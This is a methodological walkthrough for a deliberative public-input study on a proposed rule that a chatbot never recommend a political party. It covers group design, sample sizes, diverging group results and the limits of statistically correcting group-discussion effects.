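Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should never recommend a political party, and two thirds of people lean in favour of the rule.

1. **Commit to the analysis.** Before recruiting anyone, the organiser publishes the questions, the method for turning answers into a rule, and the smallest shift that would matter, say 0.10. The organiser also writes three test cases, such as a user who asks which party would do most to lower their rent.
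2. **Survey everyone privately.** The organiser recruits 688 people from the population that will use the chatbot. They rate the rule, state how certain they are, give their reasons and apply the rule to the test cases. Anyone who is neutral says which way they lean.
3. **Assign people at random within each side.** Of the 688, 200 only take surveys and 200 also read the briefing. The other 288 read the briefing and join groups of six. Half of them start in like-minded groups (16 in favour, eight against), and half in 24 mixed groups with four supporters and two opponents each.
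4. **Run the first session.** People from both sides have checked the briefing. A facilitator asks for reasons, brings in quiet members and reads out objections from the first survey. The group takes no votes and reaches no verdict.
5. **Survey everyone again, then swap.** People from like-minded groups move to mixed ones, and the reverse. Everyone answers a third time after the second session, including the two arms that never discuss.
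6. **Survey everyone a month later.** The control arms answer too, so that the organiser can separate a fading effect from ordinary drift.

The first session shows whether views shift differently in like-minded and mixed groups. The swap then tries the sequence that nobody has properly tested, although the later results are harder to analyse because two groups have by then influenced each person.

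The numbers come from a rough calculation. In the Deliberative Polls, individual answers moved by 0.203 on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.25. With a within-group correlation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 0.07 for comparing 24 like-minded groups with 200 people who only read the briefing, and about 0.08 for comparing like-minded with mixed groups. A text-based version is realistic, since the studies by Li and colleagues and by Parisi and colleagues each had more than 688 participants.

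A study large enough to measure a shift of 0.10 is not realistic for a small or hard-to-reach community, such as people recently released from prison. An organiser there might manage six discussion groups of six people, plus a few dozen people who only take the surveys. That is enough to find concerns that outsiders would miss and to notice large disagreements between groups.

### When groups from one community diverge

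Suppose six groups of six people from one community start with similar ratings and end with averages of 0.82, 0.78, 0.45, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.76. The overall average is 0.67, which describes none of the groups. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.2, chance alone would give the six group averages a standard deviation of about 0.08 (0.2/√6). Their actual standard deviation is 0.19, so something that happened in the groups probably moved them apart.

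The organiser should report all six results, with each group's starting average and spread, rather than present 0.67 as the community's view. The organiser should then find out what the two sceptical groups discussed. Perhaps someone in each pointed out that the rule would stop a chatbot from helping people who can't read a ballot guide. If so, the organiser can share that argument and the best reply to it with the other four groups, then ask everyone to rate the rule again in private.

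If the groups then converge, their original difference came largely from what each group happened to hear. If they still disagree, the report should state that the community is divided and give each side's reasons. The developer might still find a narrower rule that every group accepts, such as a ban on recommending a party unless the user asks for help comparing parties.

### The limits of statistical correction

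If like-minded discussion raised people's ratings by an average of 0.09, subtracting 0.09 from every rating to correct for this would remove the effect of good arguments along with the effect of social pressure. Because 0.09 is an average, the subtraction would also change the answers of people whose ratings hadn't moved. Someone who rated the rule at 0.9 before and after the discussion would end up at 0.81, a view they never expressed.

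Lost disagreement is even harder to restore. If discussion halves the standard deviation, a statistician can double each rating's distance from the average to match the spread in the first survey, but this assumes that everyone moved toward the average in the same proportion. If only two dissenters changed their ratings, this correction would exaggerate the differences among everyone else. It is better for the organiser to return to the dissenters' original private answers and ask them why they changed.

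Adjusting the ratings can't correct written rules. A group's draft might leave out an exception for people who need help reading a ballot guide because the one member who thought of it stayed quiet. To catch such omissions, the organiser has to compare the draft with the reasons people gave privately in the first survey, and ask the group about any that are missing.
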